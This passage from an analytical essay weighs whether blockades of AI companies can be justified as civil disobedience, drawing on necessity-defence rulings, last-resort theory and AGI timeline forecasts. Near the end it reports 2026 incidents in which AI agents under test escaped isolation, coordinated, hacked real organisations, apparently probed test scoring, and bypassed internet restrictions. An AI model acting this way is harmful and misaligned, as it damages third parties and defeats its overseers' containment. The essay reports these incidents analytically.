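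One of Boochever's arguments is that in the traditional cases, the crime itself prevents the harm. A prisoner breaks out of a burning jail and survives, or someone demolishes a house to stop a fire from spreading through a town. Obstructing a tax office could not directly stop the killing in El Salvador. At best it might persuade Congress to change its policy, a decision the protesters did not control. Stop AI is in the same position, since only governments can impose the international ban it wants.

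Boochever also held that protesters against a policy always have a legal alternative, because they can lobby Congress, however unlikely it is to listen. Elsewhere he accepted that alternatives must be reasonable, and said that nobody would expect the prisoner to wait in his cell in case someone came to save him. But for political protest, he considered the mere possibility of persuading legislators enough. This is much stricter than last resort as philosophers usually understand it, because it makes no exception for legal alternatives that are futile.

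His reason is that people who lose a political argument in a democracy should not be able to reopen it by committing a crime and asking a court to agree with them. He added that a lawful policy is not in itself a harm that courts can recognise, and that protesters often plead necessity to get publicity for their cause. Kaufmyn's statement at the start of her trial that she was "just focused on getting the message out" lends some support to that last point. But a protester can want publicity and also believe that the act was necessary, and the two seem hard to separate in a protest meant to persuade the public.

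The third judge on the panel, Ferdinand Fernandez, agreed that the protesters should lose but thought earlier rulings prevented the court from excluding the defence in every such case. He also doubted that necessity was only about producing the best results, and suggested it might depend on what conduct is right in the circumstances. Federal courts in the region still assess the evidence for necessity before a jury hears it. According to the Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, a defendant may put the defence to the jury only if her evidence, read as favourably to her as possible, establishes every element.

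In Boochever's example of direct protest, a city orders that a suspected carcinogen be added to the drinking water, and someone physically blocks the delivery. Her protest is direct because she stops a particular harm that would otherwise happen. The OpenAI blockade would be comparable only if it stopped the delivery, even if, as Stop AI might say, an AI company is making the poison. Locking an office door on a Saturday does not interrupt a system that is training in a data centre elsewhere. Blocking the data centre would be closer to Boochever's example, though the activists would still have to show which harm they had prevented.

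### The pipeline valve and the railway line

Washington State's Court of Appeals has been more willing to let protesters argue necessity. In October 2016 Kenneth Ward, a climate activist, cut a padlock at a pipeline facility near Burlington and closed a valve, which stopped the flow of tar sands oil from Canada. Activists in three other states closed similar valves the same day. The trial judge refused to let Ward present any evidence of necessity, including testimony from climate scientists. His first jury could not agree, and a second convicted him of burglary. In *State Of Washington v. Kenneth A. Ward* (Mann, 2019), the Court of Appeals overturned that conviction because the jury should have heard his necessity defence.

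Washington's version of the defence covers acts that "avoid or minimize" a harm, so Ward did not have to prevent climate change to use it, but he did have to show that his act was not purely symbolic. Mann reasoned that closing one valve briefly would do so little to reduce global warming as a whole that it could only be symbolic. But Ward also objected to tar sands oil in particular, which he considered an especially potent cause of warming, and closing the valve had kept some of it out of the country. Mann held that a protester's intention matters more than whether the protest works, provided the protest has some ability to reduce the harm.

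This helps an activist who physically interrupts the thing she objects to. It helps less if she sits outside an office, and Stop AI's demand for a permanent global ban resembles the weakest version of Ward's case, in which he was protesting against global warming in general. Kaufmyn would have done better to say that she was trying to delay OpenAI's work for a few hours, but then she could hardly claim to have prevented extinction. An activist must rely on the same aim when she argues that her protest could succeed and that it was worth the harm.

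The Washington courts disagree outright with Boochever about legal alternatives. Ward offered evidence of more than forty years of environmental campaigning, most of which had failed. A political scientist was ready to testify that the fossil fuel industry's influence made the usual political routes ineffective. Mann thought a jury should decide whether those routes were futile.

The state's Supreme Court later endorsed this approach. Owens (2021), in *State of Washington ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court*, considered the case of George Taylor, a clergyman who protested on a railway line used by coal and oil trains. A lower court had ruled that there are always reasonable legal alternatives to breaking a constitutional law. Owens replied with the example of a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a snowstorm. The trespass law is constitutional, and the hiker could in theory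 have lobbied for an exemption beforehand, but that would not have been a reasonable alternative. To get the question of legal alternatives to a jury, a defendant can offer evidence that she tried lawful methods, that she had no time to try them, or that past attempts had been futile.

Taylor had written to members of Congress, visited their offices, delivered petitions, testified on railway safety and worked on a local ballot initiative. He had also warned the railway company and chosen a time when no trains were due, so he stopped work in the yard for only 45 minutes. Owens treated the stoppage as minimal harm. Kaufmyn's decades of activism would not automatically have given her a record like Taylor's, because the causes IBTimes UK lists are nuclear disarmament, Nicaragua, Western Sahara and Palestine, none of which concerns AI. Under the Washington approach, she would have needed to show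 what she or others had tried to do about AI and why it had failed.

Both rulings decided only that a jury should hear the activist's argument, not that the activist was justified. Kaufmyn probably achieved no more than that in San Francisco.

### Legal guilt and moral justification

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end", and she praised the police for accommodating the protest. The accommodation is the stronger part of her case, because it shows that Kaufmyn could have delivered her message without blocking anyone. The safety claim is harder to assess. A chained door could be dangerous in a fire, but Jenkins did not identify anyone in her announcement whom the blockade put at risk.

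Kaufmyn had expected Russell's testimony to count for more, and said the verdict made her "really disappointed in humans" who she thought did not grasp the danger. Russell said that Kaufmyn had stood up for her beliefs and was being punished for it.

Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict supports neither interpretation. The jurors may have convicted Kaufmyn because they thought that AI was harmless, that it was dangerous but not yet an emergency, or that protesting on the pavement was an adequate alternative. Even if Russell had convinced all twelve of them that AI might kill everyone, they would still have had to convict Kaufmyn if they did not believe that a reasonable person would chain a door to prevent it.

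Even if the jury explained its verdict, that would not settle whether the blockade was morally justified. The moral test of chance of success counts any improvement in the odds, including one that comes from changing other people's minds. Boochever gives that kind of improvement no weight. A sit-in that made a good law slightly more likely and inconvenienced people for only a few minutes could therefore be proportionate and still have no defence under his reasoning.

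Judges have good reasons to be stricter than philosophers. Any exception they make for AI activists will also be available to people who are just as sure of worse causes, and Boochever thought the law could not function if each person's own beliefs decided which harms excused a crime. This reasoning can justify punishing some people who acted rightly, so a conviction does not show that the protesters acted wrongly. An acquittal would not have shown that they acted rightly either, since, as Mann points out, jurors can acquit a defendant they believe is guilty.

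## Last resort: whether lawful channels have been exhausted

An activist who has written to her senator ten times can always write an eleventh letter. If last resort required her to use up every lawful method first, the test would rule out all civil disobedience. So anyone who applies the test has to say how much lawful effort must fail before it is met.

### How much failure is enough

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz thinks citizens of a liberal democracy should pursue their grievances through legal channels, though he accepts that individual acts of disobedience can still be justified. His presumption makes sense if the channels work about equally well for everyone. But powerful people often oppose causes that only a minority supports, and Rawls concedes that legal channels may then work poorly.

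Rawls holds that a dissenter may reasonably conclude that further lawful attempts would be fruitless if earlier ones have shown the majority to be immovable or apathetic. A blockade might make apathetic people think about an issue they had not considered, but it is not obvious why it would sway immovable people, who have already made up their minds.

Brownlee looks at the method instead of the audience. A method is absolutely futile if it could never work, such as standing on one's head to save a drowning child. It is relatively futile if it could work in principle but is too slow for the crisis. Someone who throws single buckets of water on a burning house may eventually put out the fire, but not before the house is destroyed.

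Brownlee thinks relative futility is enough to meet the last-resort test. People in a democracy can always vote, so a test of absolute futility would forbid all disobedience there. She says that when the US Supreme Court removed the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, it in effect told women to vote. But thousands of women and girls would still have to carry unwanted pregnancies between elections.

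She adds that the verdict stands even when there are early signs of political will, if the crisis is growing faster. Her standard is therefore much more generous to activists than Rawls's, because a lawful campaign could be making progress and still count as futile. It also makes the verdict on AI protest depend on how soon the danger will arrive.

Rawls and Brownlee agree that other people's lawful attempts count toward the last-resort test. Brownlee argues that if many people's attempts have failed, it would be unrealistic to expect one more to succeed, so a first-time protester can meet the test as well as a veteran can. This seems right, since it would be odd to require every newcomer to send a hopeless letter before blocking an entrance.

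But other people's failures are only informative if they tried something similar. We can learn little about the prospects of a treaty campaign from the failure of a petition for a six-month pause, or about what two million people could do from the failure of twenty. The image of the single bucket is also misleading about groups, because an activist who joins a blockade is already acting with others. The fair comparison is with what the same people could do together lawfully.

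### What lawful advocates have asked for and obtained

The two best-known open letters asked for very different things. The 2023 letter called for an immediate pause of at least six months. If the laboratories would not pause quickly, it said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" (quoted in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Why aren’t we engaging in direct action*). The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

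In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number soon passed 1,200. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signatories wanted the ability to slow development if necessary, not a pause. Some had doubts even about that, including Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking.

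Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic quickly welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment. Sam Altman said the industry might have to slow down so that society could prepare. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi called it the most important open letter in years and credited its careful wording, which let people sign without agreeing that anyone should slow down yet.

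The later letter was better received partly because it asked for much less, so its reception is weak evidence that letters could win a ban. The letter is still relevant to people who want a ban, because its signatories said that the world lacks the means to slow AI development everywhere at once, and a global pause would need those means.

Advocates working inside governments won several early safety measures. Transformer credits this approach with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which included transparency rules, and with the British AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models. It also credits advocates with the EU AI Act's 2024 requirements for transparency and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). But the Trump administration rescinded Biden's order, and in July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December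 2027 or later.

California, Colorado and New York have also passed laws regulating AI, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. In November 2026 voters elected Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of the California and Colorado laws, to the US House of Representatives, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. None of these laws stops a company from building a more powerful system.

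The proposal closest to what the blockaders want is in Congress. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. Their summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence broadly enough to include systems that only match human performance across many tasks, so the ban would probably cover AGI too, as Stop AI demands. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

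PauseAI would also get much of what it wants. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, companies could not train systems above a set amount of computing power, initially 10²⁵ operations, until a new federal department had staff and safety rules.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but that it faced "long odds" in a Congress that Republicans then controlled. Both versions of the bill went to committee. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive his in January 2027.

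President Trump prefers voluntary measures, and one of his executive orders rules out compulsory licensing before companies release new models. On 29 September 2026 he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord, which covers internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. Nobody can enforce the accord in court.

Diplomacy has also produced a result, though much less than a treaty. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists four aims for the dialogue, none of which is to slow development: preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and letting each side alert the other to serious incidents.

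Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in China in November that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement recorded the agreement. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

Courts and regulators are most useful to people whom AI has already harmed. Pi and colleagues examined 43 disputes in which individuals brought complaints and lawsuits over matters such as harmful chatbot answers, copyright and unfair exam grades, and found that it helps if a harm is tangible and someone is clearly responsible for it. A future extinction is neither tangible nor easy to attribute to one company, and nobody would be alive to bring a case afterwards. Even a favourable ruling can be hard to enforce. The facial recognition company Clearview AI ignored European privacy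 fines because it had no offices or assets in the EU.

Employees have more leverage over companies. Pi and colleagues cite the staff protests that ended Google's contracts for Project Maven, an American military AI programme. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a group opposing AI regulation after many of his employees objected.

Companies have been less responsive to outsiders. Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind answered the hunger strikers of 2025. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026, but it did so after security incidents involving its own agents, and it reserved the decision about when to resume for itself.

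### How the verdict depends on the aim

Lawful advocacy has clearly not failed across the board. Whether a blockade could be a last resort depends on what the blockaders want.

| Aim | Furthest point reached by December 2026 | Could a blockade be a last resort? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules, such as testing and transparency | Laws in several states and the EU, some of them delayed | Hardly, because lawful advocates keep winning such rules |
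| Tools for slowing AI everywhere at once | Support from OpenAI and Anthropic | Not yet, because the request dates only from July |
| A temporary pause on advanced AI | A bill in committee | Possibly, if the bill has no realistic prospect |
| A permanent international ban | The same bill, and no treaty | Possibly, but a blockade may have no better prospect |

An activist whose blockade aims to make companies publish their safety tests would need to show that lawful attempts to get those tests published had failed. She could not rely on the failure of the 2023 letter instead.

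The table also shows that the more extreme a demand is, the easier it is to establish that lawful methods have failed to achieve it. This is a problem for last resort as a test, since a group that wanted to abolish computers could show that it had been rejected every time. Requiring a just cause solves part of the problem, because a group with a bad aim cannot justify a blockade however often people have turned it down. But even a reasonable demand can fail for good reasons, and a test based only on failure leaves those reasons out.

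### Closed channels and refusals

A channel is closed if it could not bring about a change no matter how many people supported that change. San Francisco's board of supervisors, for example, is closed to anyone who wants an international ban. Congress is open to supporters of the Sanders bill because it could pass the bill if enough members wanted to, so a defeat there would be a refusal.

If the last-resort test only compares methods by their chances of success, it makes no difference whether a channel is closed or is open but sure to fail. A petition that officials are certain to reject is as useless as one that nobody will open. The difference matters to people who think the outcome of a fair procedure deserves some respect even when it is wrong. They can accept that an activist should try something else when a channel is closed. If she blocks a door because she lost a vote, they will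 suspect her of using pressure because her arguments failed.

Rawls's standard does not fully answer this worry, because an immovable majority may have listened carefully and disagreed. His examples make the problem look easier than it is, because they involve wrongs such as denying a minority the vote, which a majority has no right to do however carefully it has deliberated. If a majority considers the evidence on AI and decides that the danger is small, it may be making a terrible mistake, but it is less obviously exceeding its authority.

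Neither Congress nor the public has yet refused a ban. The bill was about eight weeks old when Stop AI sat down in front of Anthropic's doors on 19 November 2026, and a new Congress was due in January. Democrats had just won control of both houses, helped by voter anger about data centres, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). The Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari wanted a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of her party's agenda. Stop AI therefore had little reason to conclude that nobody in government would listen.

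Activists can reasonably reply that an opponent of regulation needs to win only once, in the House, in the Senate or at the president's desk. A spokesman for Leading the Future, a funding network that wants light regulation of AI, told reporters that no AI bill could pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A ban would probably also have to survive a veto from a president who has promised not to "stifle" AI and whose term runs until January 2029. So the federal channel is open, but a ban is unlikely to get through it for two years. If that is too long to wait, the channel could count as futile on Brownlee's view.

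The public's view is not entirely clear. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. This makes it hard to call the majority apathetic, and it suggests that officials are more opposed to strict rules than voters are. But people can expect AI to be harmful without wanting to ban it. Many voters in November were worried about data centres near their homes, and some candidates campaigned on inequality.

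At the time of the February 2025 blockade, there was no Sanders bill and no letter from a thousand insiders, and Trump had already rescinded Biden's order. Wynd Kaufmyn and her companions could therefore say more plausibly that the people in power were ignoring them. But no large lawful movement existed, so they could not say that one had tried and failed.

### Whether the movement has tried hard enough

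That last fact gives critics a strong objection. Stop AI's blockades began only seventeen months after PauseAI was founded. Rosa Parks, by contrast, refused to give up her bus seat in 1955, twelve years after she joined the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. As Brownlee recounts, Parks spent her first decade as a member registering voters, seeking justice for victims of racist violence and pressing for desegregation.

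The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody could have campaigned in the 2010s against systems that did not exist. But the largest lawful protests have attracted only hundreds of people, which also suggests that lawful channels have not been exhausted. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told an interviewer that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". The research organisation Social Change Lab concluded in 2025 that most advocacy had relied on experts and insiders and had little connection with the wider public.

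Some advocates were recommending disruption before anyone had seriously attempted mass lawful protest. The Effective Altruism Forum post that quotes the 2023 letter argues that direct action on AI is "extremely neglected", and its options include roadblocks, office occupations and sabotage of computing equipment. The post also lists walkouts by AI researchers and large lawful marches, which were just as neglected.

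Lawful organising has already impeded the construction of data centres. Forty-three American cities voted in 2026 to restrict it, and Pi and colleagues describe local activists who blocked data centres in Indiana and Missouri. Such campaigns interfere with AI's physical infrastructure far more than chaining an office door does. Most of their supporters have concerns other than extinction, and a company may be able to build elsewhere, but people who fear extinction could join these campaigns now without breaking any law.

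Some people who worry about AI do not want a mass movement. The writer Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer, thinks crude slogans would take over such a movement and lead to misguided policy. If he is right, that is a reason not to try lawful mass organising, but it is a stronger reason not to hold a blockade, which cannot convey much more than a slogan.

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which quickly changed public opinion. But Parliament did not prohibit the trade until 1807, twenty years after the abolitionists founded their committee, and slavery itself lasted about three more decades. People who expect superintelligence within a few years can fairly say they do not have that long.

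Another defence of the activists is that company money has distorted the lawful channels, so telling them to keep lobbying and voting is naive. Crypto and AI companies spent $250 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Leading the Future, whose backers include Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million and supported 48 candidates for Congress, at least 41 of whom won.

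Yet the money bought less than those figures suggest, because many of the 41 were in safe seats. The industries did badly in competitive races, where White counted nine defeats in the first twelve that news organisations called. Her figures don't isolate the effect of AI money, because the crypto industry's main fund alone spent $166 million. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both of the main AI funding networks largely stayed out of general election contests after the primaries, so the November results are also limited evidence.

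Public First, a network that Anthropic partly funds, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter rules, and ten of its seventeen candidates for Congress won. Its best-known defeat was Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who lost a Democratic primary in June. According to NDTV Profit, Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, which complicates the way his loss is often taken as proof of the industry's power.

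The complaint about money is more convincing from people who want a ban. Both networks promote AI and get most of their money from the technology industry. They disagree about how strictly to regulate companies, but neither is campaigning to stop them. A candidate who favours tougher safety rules can hope for millions of dollars from Public First, but one who wants to prohibit superintelligence has no comparable backer. Company money can therefore narrow the debate even when the industry's preferred candidates lose. Blocking a bill is also easier than passing one, so a donor who opposes a bill may need only a few senators' support.

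Those are good reasons to expect a lawful campaign for a ban to be slow and difficult, but they don't show that it would be futile. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear voters on this issue much more than they fear pro-AI spending. If he is right, the way to overcome the industry's money is to turn out a great many voters, which neither PauseAI nor Stop AI has yet done. Stop AI might answer that blockades are how a small group attracts the crowds it needs, but its organisers would then have to show that a blockade recruits better than a lawful march.

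## Last resort when time may be short

A lawful campaign that will succeed in ten years is good enough if the danger is thirty years away and useless if it is five years away. Many of the people who block doors think the danger is close, and that this excuses them from working through the lawful options first. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Dangerous AI may arrive soon.
2. Lawful reform will probably take longer.
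3. A remedy that comes too late is no remedy.
4. So lawful methods stop being a reasonable alternative, and disruption becomes a last resort, earlier than if there were plenty of time.

The third premise, which applies Brownlee's idea of relative futility to a deadline, is hard to dispute, but the first two depend on forecasts. The argument also needs the premise that disruption works faster, which activists tend to leave out. If a campaign of blockades takes as long as a campaign of lobbying, a short deadline hurts both equally.

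Rawls says that in extreme cases there may be no duty to try legal means first, which seems to support the activists. But in his example, a legislature outlaws the religion of a weak and defenceless minority, and the majority's open hostility, rather than a shortage of time, releases the minority from the duty. He does mention time when he discusses conscientious refusal, which means declining to obey a direct order or legal requirement. He says a soldier need not carry out an evil command while waiting for an appeal to a higher authority.

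An engineer told to train a system she considers dangerous is in roughly the soldier's position and can refuse at once. Someone who blocks a door is trying to stop other people from working, which needs more justification than refusing to take part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says disobedience may be justifiable when there is no time to coordinate with other groups. That is closer to the protesters' situation, but it excuses them only from Rawls's coordination condition.

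### Imminence as a sign of necessity

Philosophers and lawyers have long debated acting early in war and self-defence. A pre-emptive war responds to an attack that is about to happen, and a preventive war responds to a more distant threat. Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, gives Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in the Six Day War as an example of pre-emption. His example of prevention is Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, when the United States was not an immediate threat but might have become one. Most writers now accept some pre-emptive wars, but far fewer accept preventive ones.

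The classic legal standard is very strict. After British forces destroyed the ship Caroline in 1837, the American Secretary of State Daniel Webster said the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Hardly any organised protest could meet that standard, because organisers have to deliberate.

Allhoff thinks imminence matters only because it is a sign that force is necessary. A more distant threat usually leaves more chances to deal with it in some other way. To separate imminence from necessity, he imagines Carl and Denise, who work on a space station and have each vowed to kill the other. Carl is outside making repairs with a gun on him, and Denise is about to disconnect his tether. His suit would keep him alive for two days, so his death is not imminent, but Allhoff thinks he is allowed to shoot her because this is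 his only chance to save himself.

The case shows that the last chance to act can pass well before the harm arrives. Activists see AI the same way. If a company builds a system that nobody can control, a law against building it will then be useless, even if the catastrophe is still years away. So they need to show only that the chance to prevent the catastrophe is about to pass, not that the catastrophe is imminent.

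But in Allhoff's example, Carl knows what Denise intends, that nobody can rescue him and that his shot will save him. AI activists have no comparable certainty, which makes their case harder. Allhoff concedes that outside thought experiments, distant threats that really call for force will often be a "philosophical fiction". He thinks the best argument for keeping the imminence rule is practical, because the rule restrains people who are too ready to claim necessity.

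The political theorist Michael Walzer takes a middle position in *Just and Unjust Wars*. He rejects Webster's standard and allows a first strike against a "sufficient threat", which requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk. AI companies are openly preparing to build the systems that activists fear, and activists claim that waiting magnifies the risk. But no AI company shows any intent to injure people. Activists could answer that Walzer was setting conditions for killing, and that recklessness is enough to justify blocking a door. That seems reasonable, but it means his account does not support them as written.

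The legal philosopher Kimberly Kessler Ferzan defends the stricter rule in *Defending Imminence* (2004). As Allhoff explains, she worries that a test of necessity alone leaves out what the supposed aggressor has intended or done. In her example, a man is having an affair with the wife of a jealous friend who always carries a gun. He is sure the friend will kill him on finding out. Ferzan says he may not kill the friend first, because the friend has not yet done or intended anything. Allhoff replies that the man could flee or ask for police protection, but that he may shoot if he has no other way to survive. Ferzan's objection has less force against AI protest, because AI companies are already doing what activists want them to stop.

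The activists' reasoning also resembles the Bush administration's case for acting early against weapons of mass destruction. According to Ferzan, the administration argued that it was unfair to expect a state to wait until a threat was imminent, because once an enemy had used such weapons it would be too late. In March 2003 it invaded Iraq, where inspectors later found no stockpiles. The administration was right about the danger of waiting when an enemy has such weapons, but that danger was not evidence that Iraq had any. Similarly, the third premise of the urgency argument can make the first seem better supported than it is.

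Another worry about preventive war is that letting every country act early would lead to more wars. The philosopher Randall Dipert accepts that preventive war appears to break just war rules such as last resort, but he argues from simulations in game theory that this worry is mistaken. Even if he is right about countries, his result may not carry over to protest. Organisers give up far less to mount a blockade than a government does to wage a war, so a rule that let every worried group skip the lawful stage could easily produce many more blockades.

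Allhoff notes that Ferzan thinks imminence helps define what counts as aggression, but he thinks it only indicates whether other options remain. If Allhoff is right, it makes sense to compare the options directly, which the test of last resort already does by weighing each option's harm against its chance of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* suggests that an option counts only if the defender has evidence of it. The comparison can also include a deadline.

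### How a deadline changes the comparison

Suppose the risk that dangerous AI arrives in any given year is always the same, provided it has not arrived already. The time until it arrives then follows what statisticians call an exponential distribution. Let m be the median in years, so that there is an even chance of its arriving within m years. A remedy that takes L years comes in time with probability

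2^(−L/m)

The chance that a remedy will arrive in time halves with every m years it takes. Suppose that lawful reform would take four years and that disruption would cut this to three. These figures are invented, and using them grants the activists a premise they leave out, that disruption would bring reform sooner.

| Median deadline (m) | Chance a four-year route is in time | Chance a three-year route is in time | Gain from disruption |
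|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 2 years | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 6 months | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.01 |

Saving a year hardly matters when the median is 24 years, because either route will probably be in time, or when it is six months, because both will almost certainly be too late. The gain in the chance of being in time is greatest, at just over 0.10, when the median is about 2.4 years. Urgency therefore strengthens the case for disruption only up to a point, beyond which it weakens the case for any protest that takes years to work.

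By the same calculation, each year spent trying lawful methods first multiplies the chance of being in time by 2^(−1/m), which is 0.97 for a 24-year median, 0.71 for a two-year median and 0.25 for a six-month median. Someone who expects AGI in the middle of the century loses only about 3% of her chance by spending a year on petitions, while someone with a two-year median loses more than a quarter.

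The comparison so far assumes that both routes would win given enough time. Suppose instead that a lawful campaign has a 20% chance of winning given enough time, and that a disruptive campaign would be a year faster. With a two-year median, the disruptive campaign is more likely than the lawful one to win in time only if its own chance of winning given enough time is above about 14%. With a 24-year median, that chance must be above 19%, so even a small loss of public support would cancel the benefit of speed.

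If both campaigns have a 20% chance of success, disruption raises the overall chance by only about two percentage points, even with a two-year median. Whether that gain can justify the extra harm depends on how large the catastrophe would be, which falls under the proportionality test.

### What current forecasts imply

Forecasts of m differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), uses one of the most demanding definitions of AGI: AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its survey of April and May 2026, the experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and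 the superforecasters' was 2047.

In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, gave much earlier dates. They predicted August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a set of language, exam and video game tests, and October 2032 for the first "general AI system", which must also show practical skills such as assembling a model car.

People at AI companies tend to talk about AI that does AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI repeated its target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic said in June that, if the trend held, AI systems could in 2027 manage tasks that take a person weeks. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. If the yearly risk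 is constant, the 60% figure implies a median of about two years.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in April 2026 that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Deriving a deadline from this rate requires deciding how long a task must be before AI that can complete it is dangerous. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that one leading model could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time, though it warned that its tests are unreliable beyond that length. If the danger began with projects that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, it would be seven doublings away, in the second half of 2028, close to the earlier Metaculus date.

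The next table applies the forecasts to the example, counting time from December 2026. The first row includes the 20% chance of no AGI this century, since either route would then have enough time.

| Forecast | Median (m) | Four-year route in time | Three-year route in time | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, AGI | 24 years, if it comes before 2100 | 91% | 93% | 2 |
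| Metaculus, general AI system | 5.8 years | 62% | 70% | 8 |
| Clark, AI that builds its successor | 2 years | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 1.7 years | 20% | 29% | 10 |
| OpenAI's target, automated AI researcher | 1.3 years | 12% | 20% | 8 |

The gain is much the same for every forecast except the first. Activists therefore do not need to settle whether the deadline is 2028 or 2032, but it matters a great deal whether it is that soon or in the middle of the century. Someone equally persuaded by the Institute's experts and by Clark would expect a gain of about six points.

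None of these is a forecast of danger. A system could pass all the Metaculus tests and be harmless, or fail some of them and still help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's date is a goal, and companies have commercial reasons to sound confident about their progress. The Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Activists who quote only the earliest dates and critics who quote only 2050 are both being selective.

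### Whether the danger has already arrived

Some activists say no forecast is needed because the events of 2026 show that the danger is already present. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot.

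These incidents support the first premise of the urgency argument by showing that companies can fail to contain systems they are deliberately testing under restrictions, and can be slow to notice. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible for the July attack until 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. This is a good reason to worry about relying on companies to raise the alarm in time.

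But the harm was the kind that human hackers cause, and people were still able to stop it. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI later paused training and shelved the release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Showing that an unstoppable system is close would take much more evidence.

Activists can also protest against an intrusion that has already happened as a present wrong, without having to satisfy any test of imminence. But such an intrusion most directly supports demands for secure testing and prompt disclosure, which had begun to receive attention through lawful channels. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September. To argue from these incidents for a permanent ban on superintelligence, activists still need a forecast of future harm.

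### Objections to acting early

One objection is that people can claim urgency indefinitely. The example above has this fault, because when the yearly risk is constant, the median stays two years away no matter how many years pass without the event. A group that reasoned this way would never have to try lawful methods.

The best reply is that a rule against ever claiming urgency would leave people helpless in a real emergency. Activists can make their claims easier to check by saying in advance what they expect to happen, by when, and what they will do if it doesn't. They can also rely on forecasts by people outside the movement. If the predicted dates keep moving later, the case for skipping the lawful stage should weaken.

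A related complaint is that the movement has already raised a false alarm. Companies have since released many of the systems that the March 2023 open letter was meant to stop, and humanity has survived.

The letter asked for a pause rather than predicting disaster by a certain date, so it was not simply wrong. Years without a catastrophe do count as evidence, but how much depends on what people had predicted. Suppose that in 2023 one person thought the risk of catastrophe was 20% a year, and another thought it was 1%. The chance of three years without one is 51% on the first view and 97% on the second, so those years should roughly halve the odds of the first view relative to the second. Someone who thought the risk was 5% a year would have to revise her view much less.

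Critics can also point out that protest campaigns usually take years. More than two years after Stop AI's first blockades, no government has banned superintelligence. If time is very short, a tactic that changes public opinion slowly is no better than the petitions it replaces.

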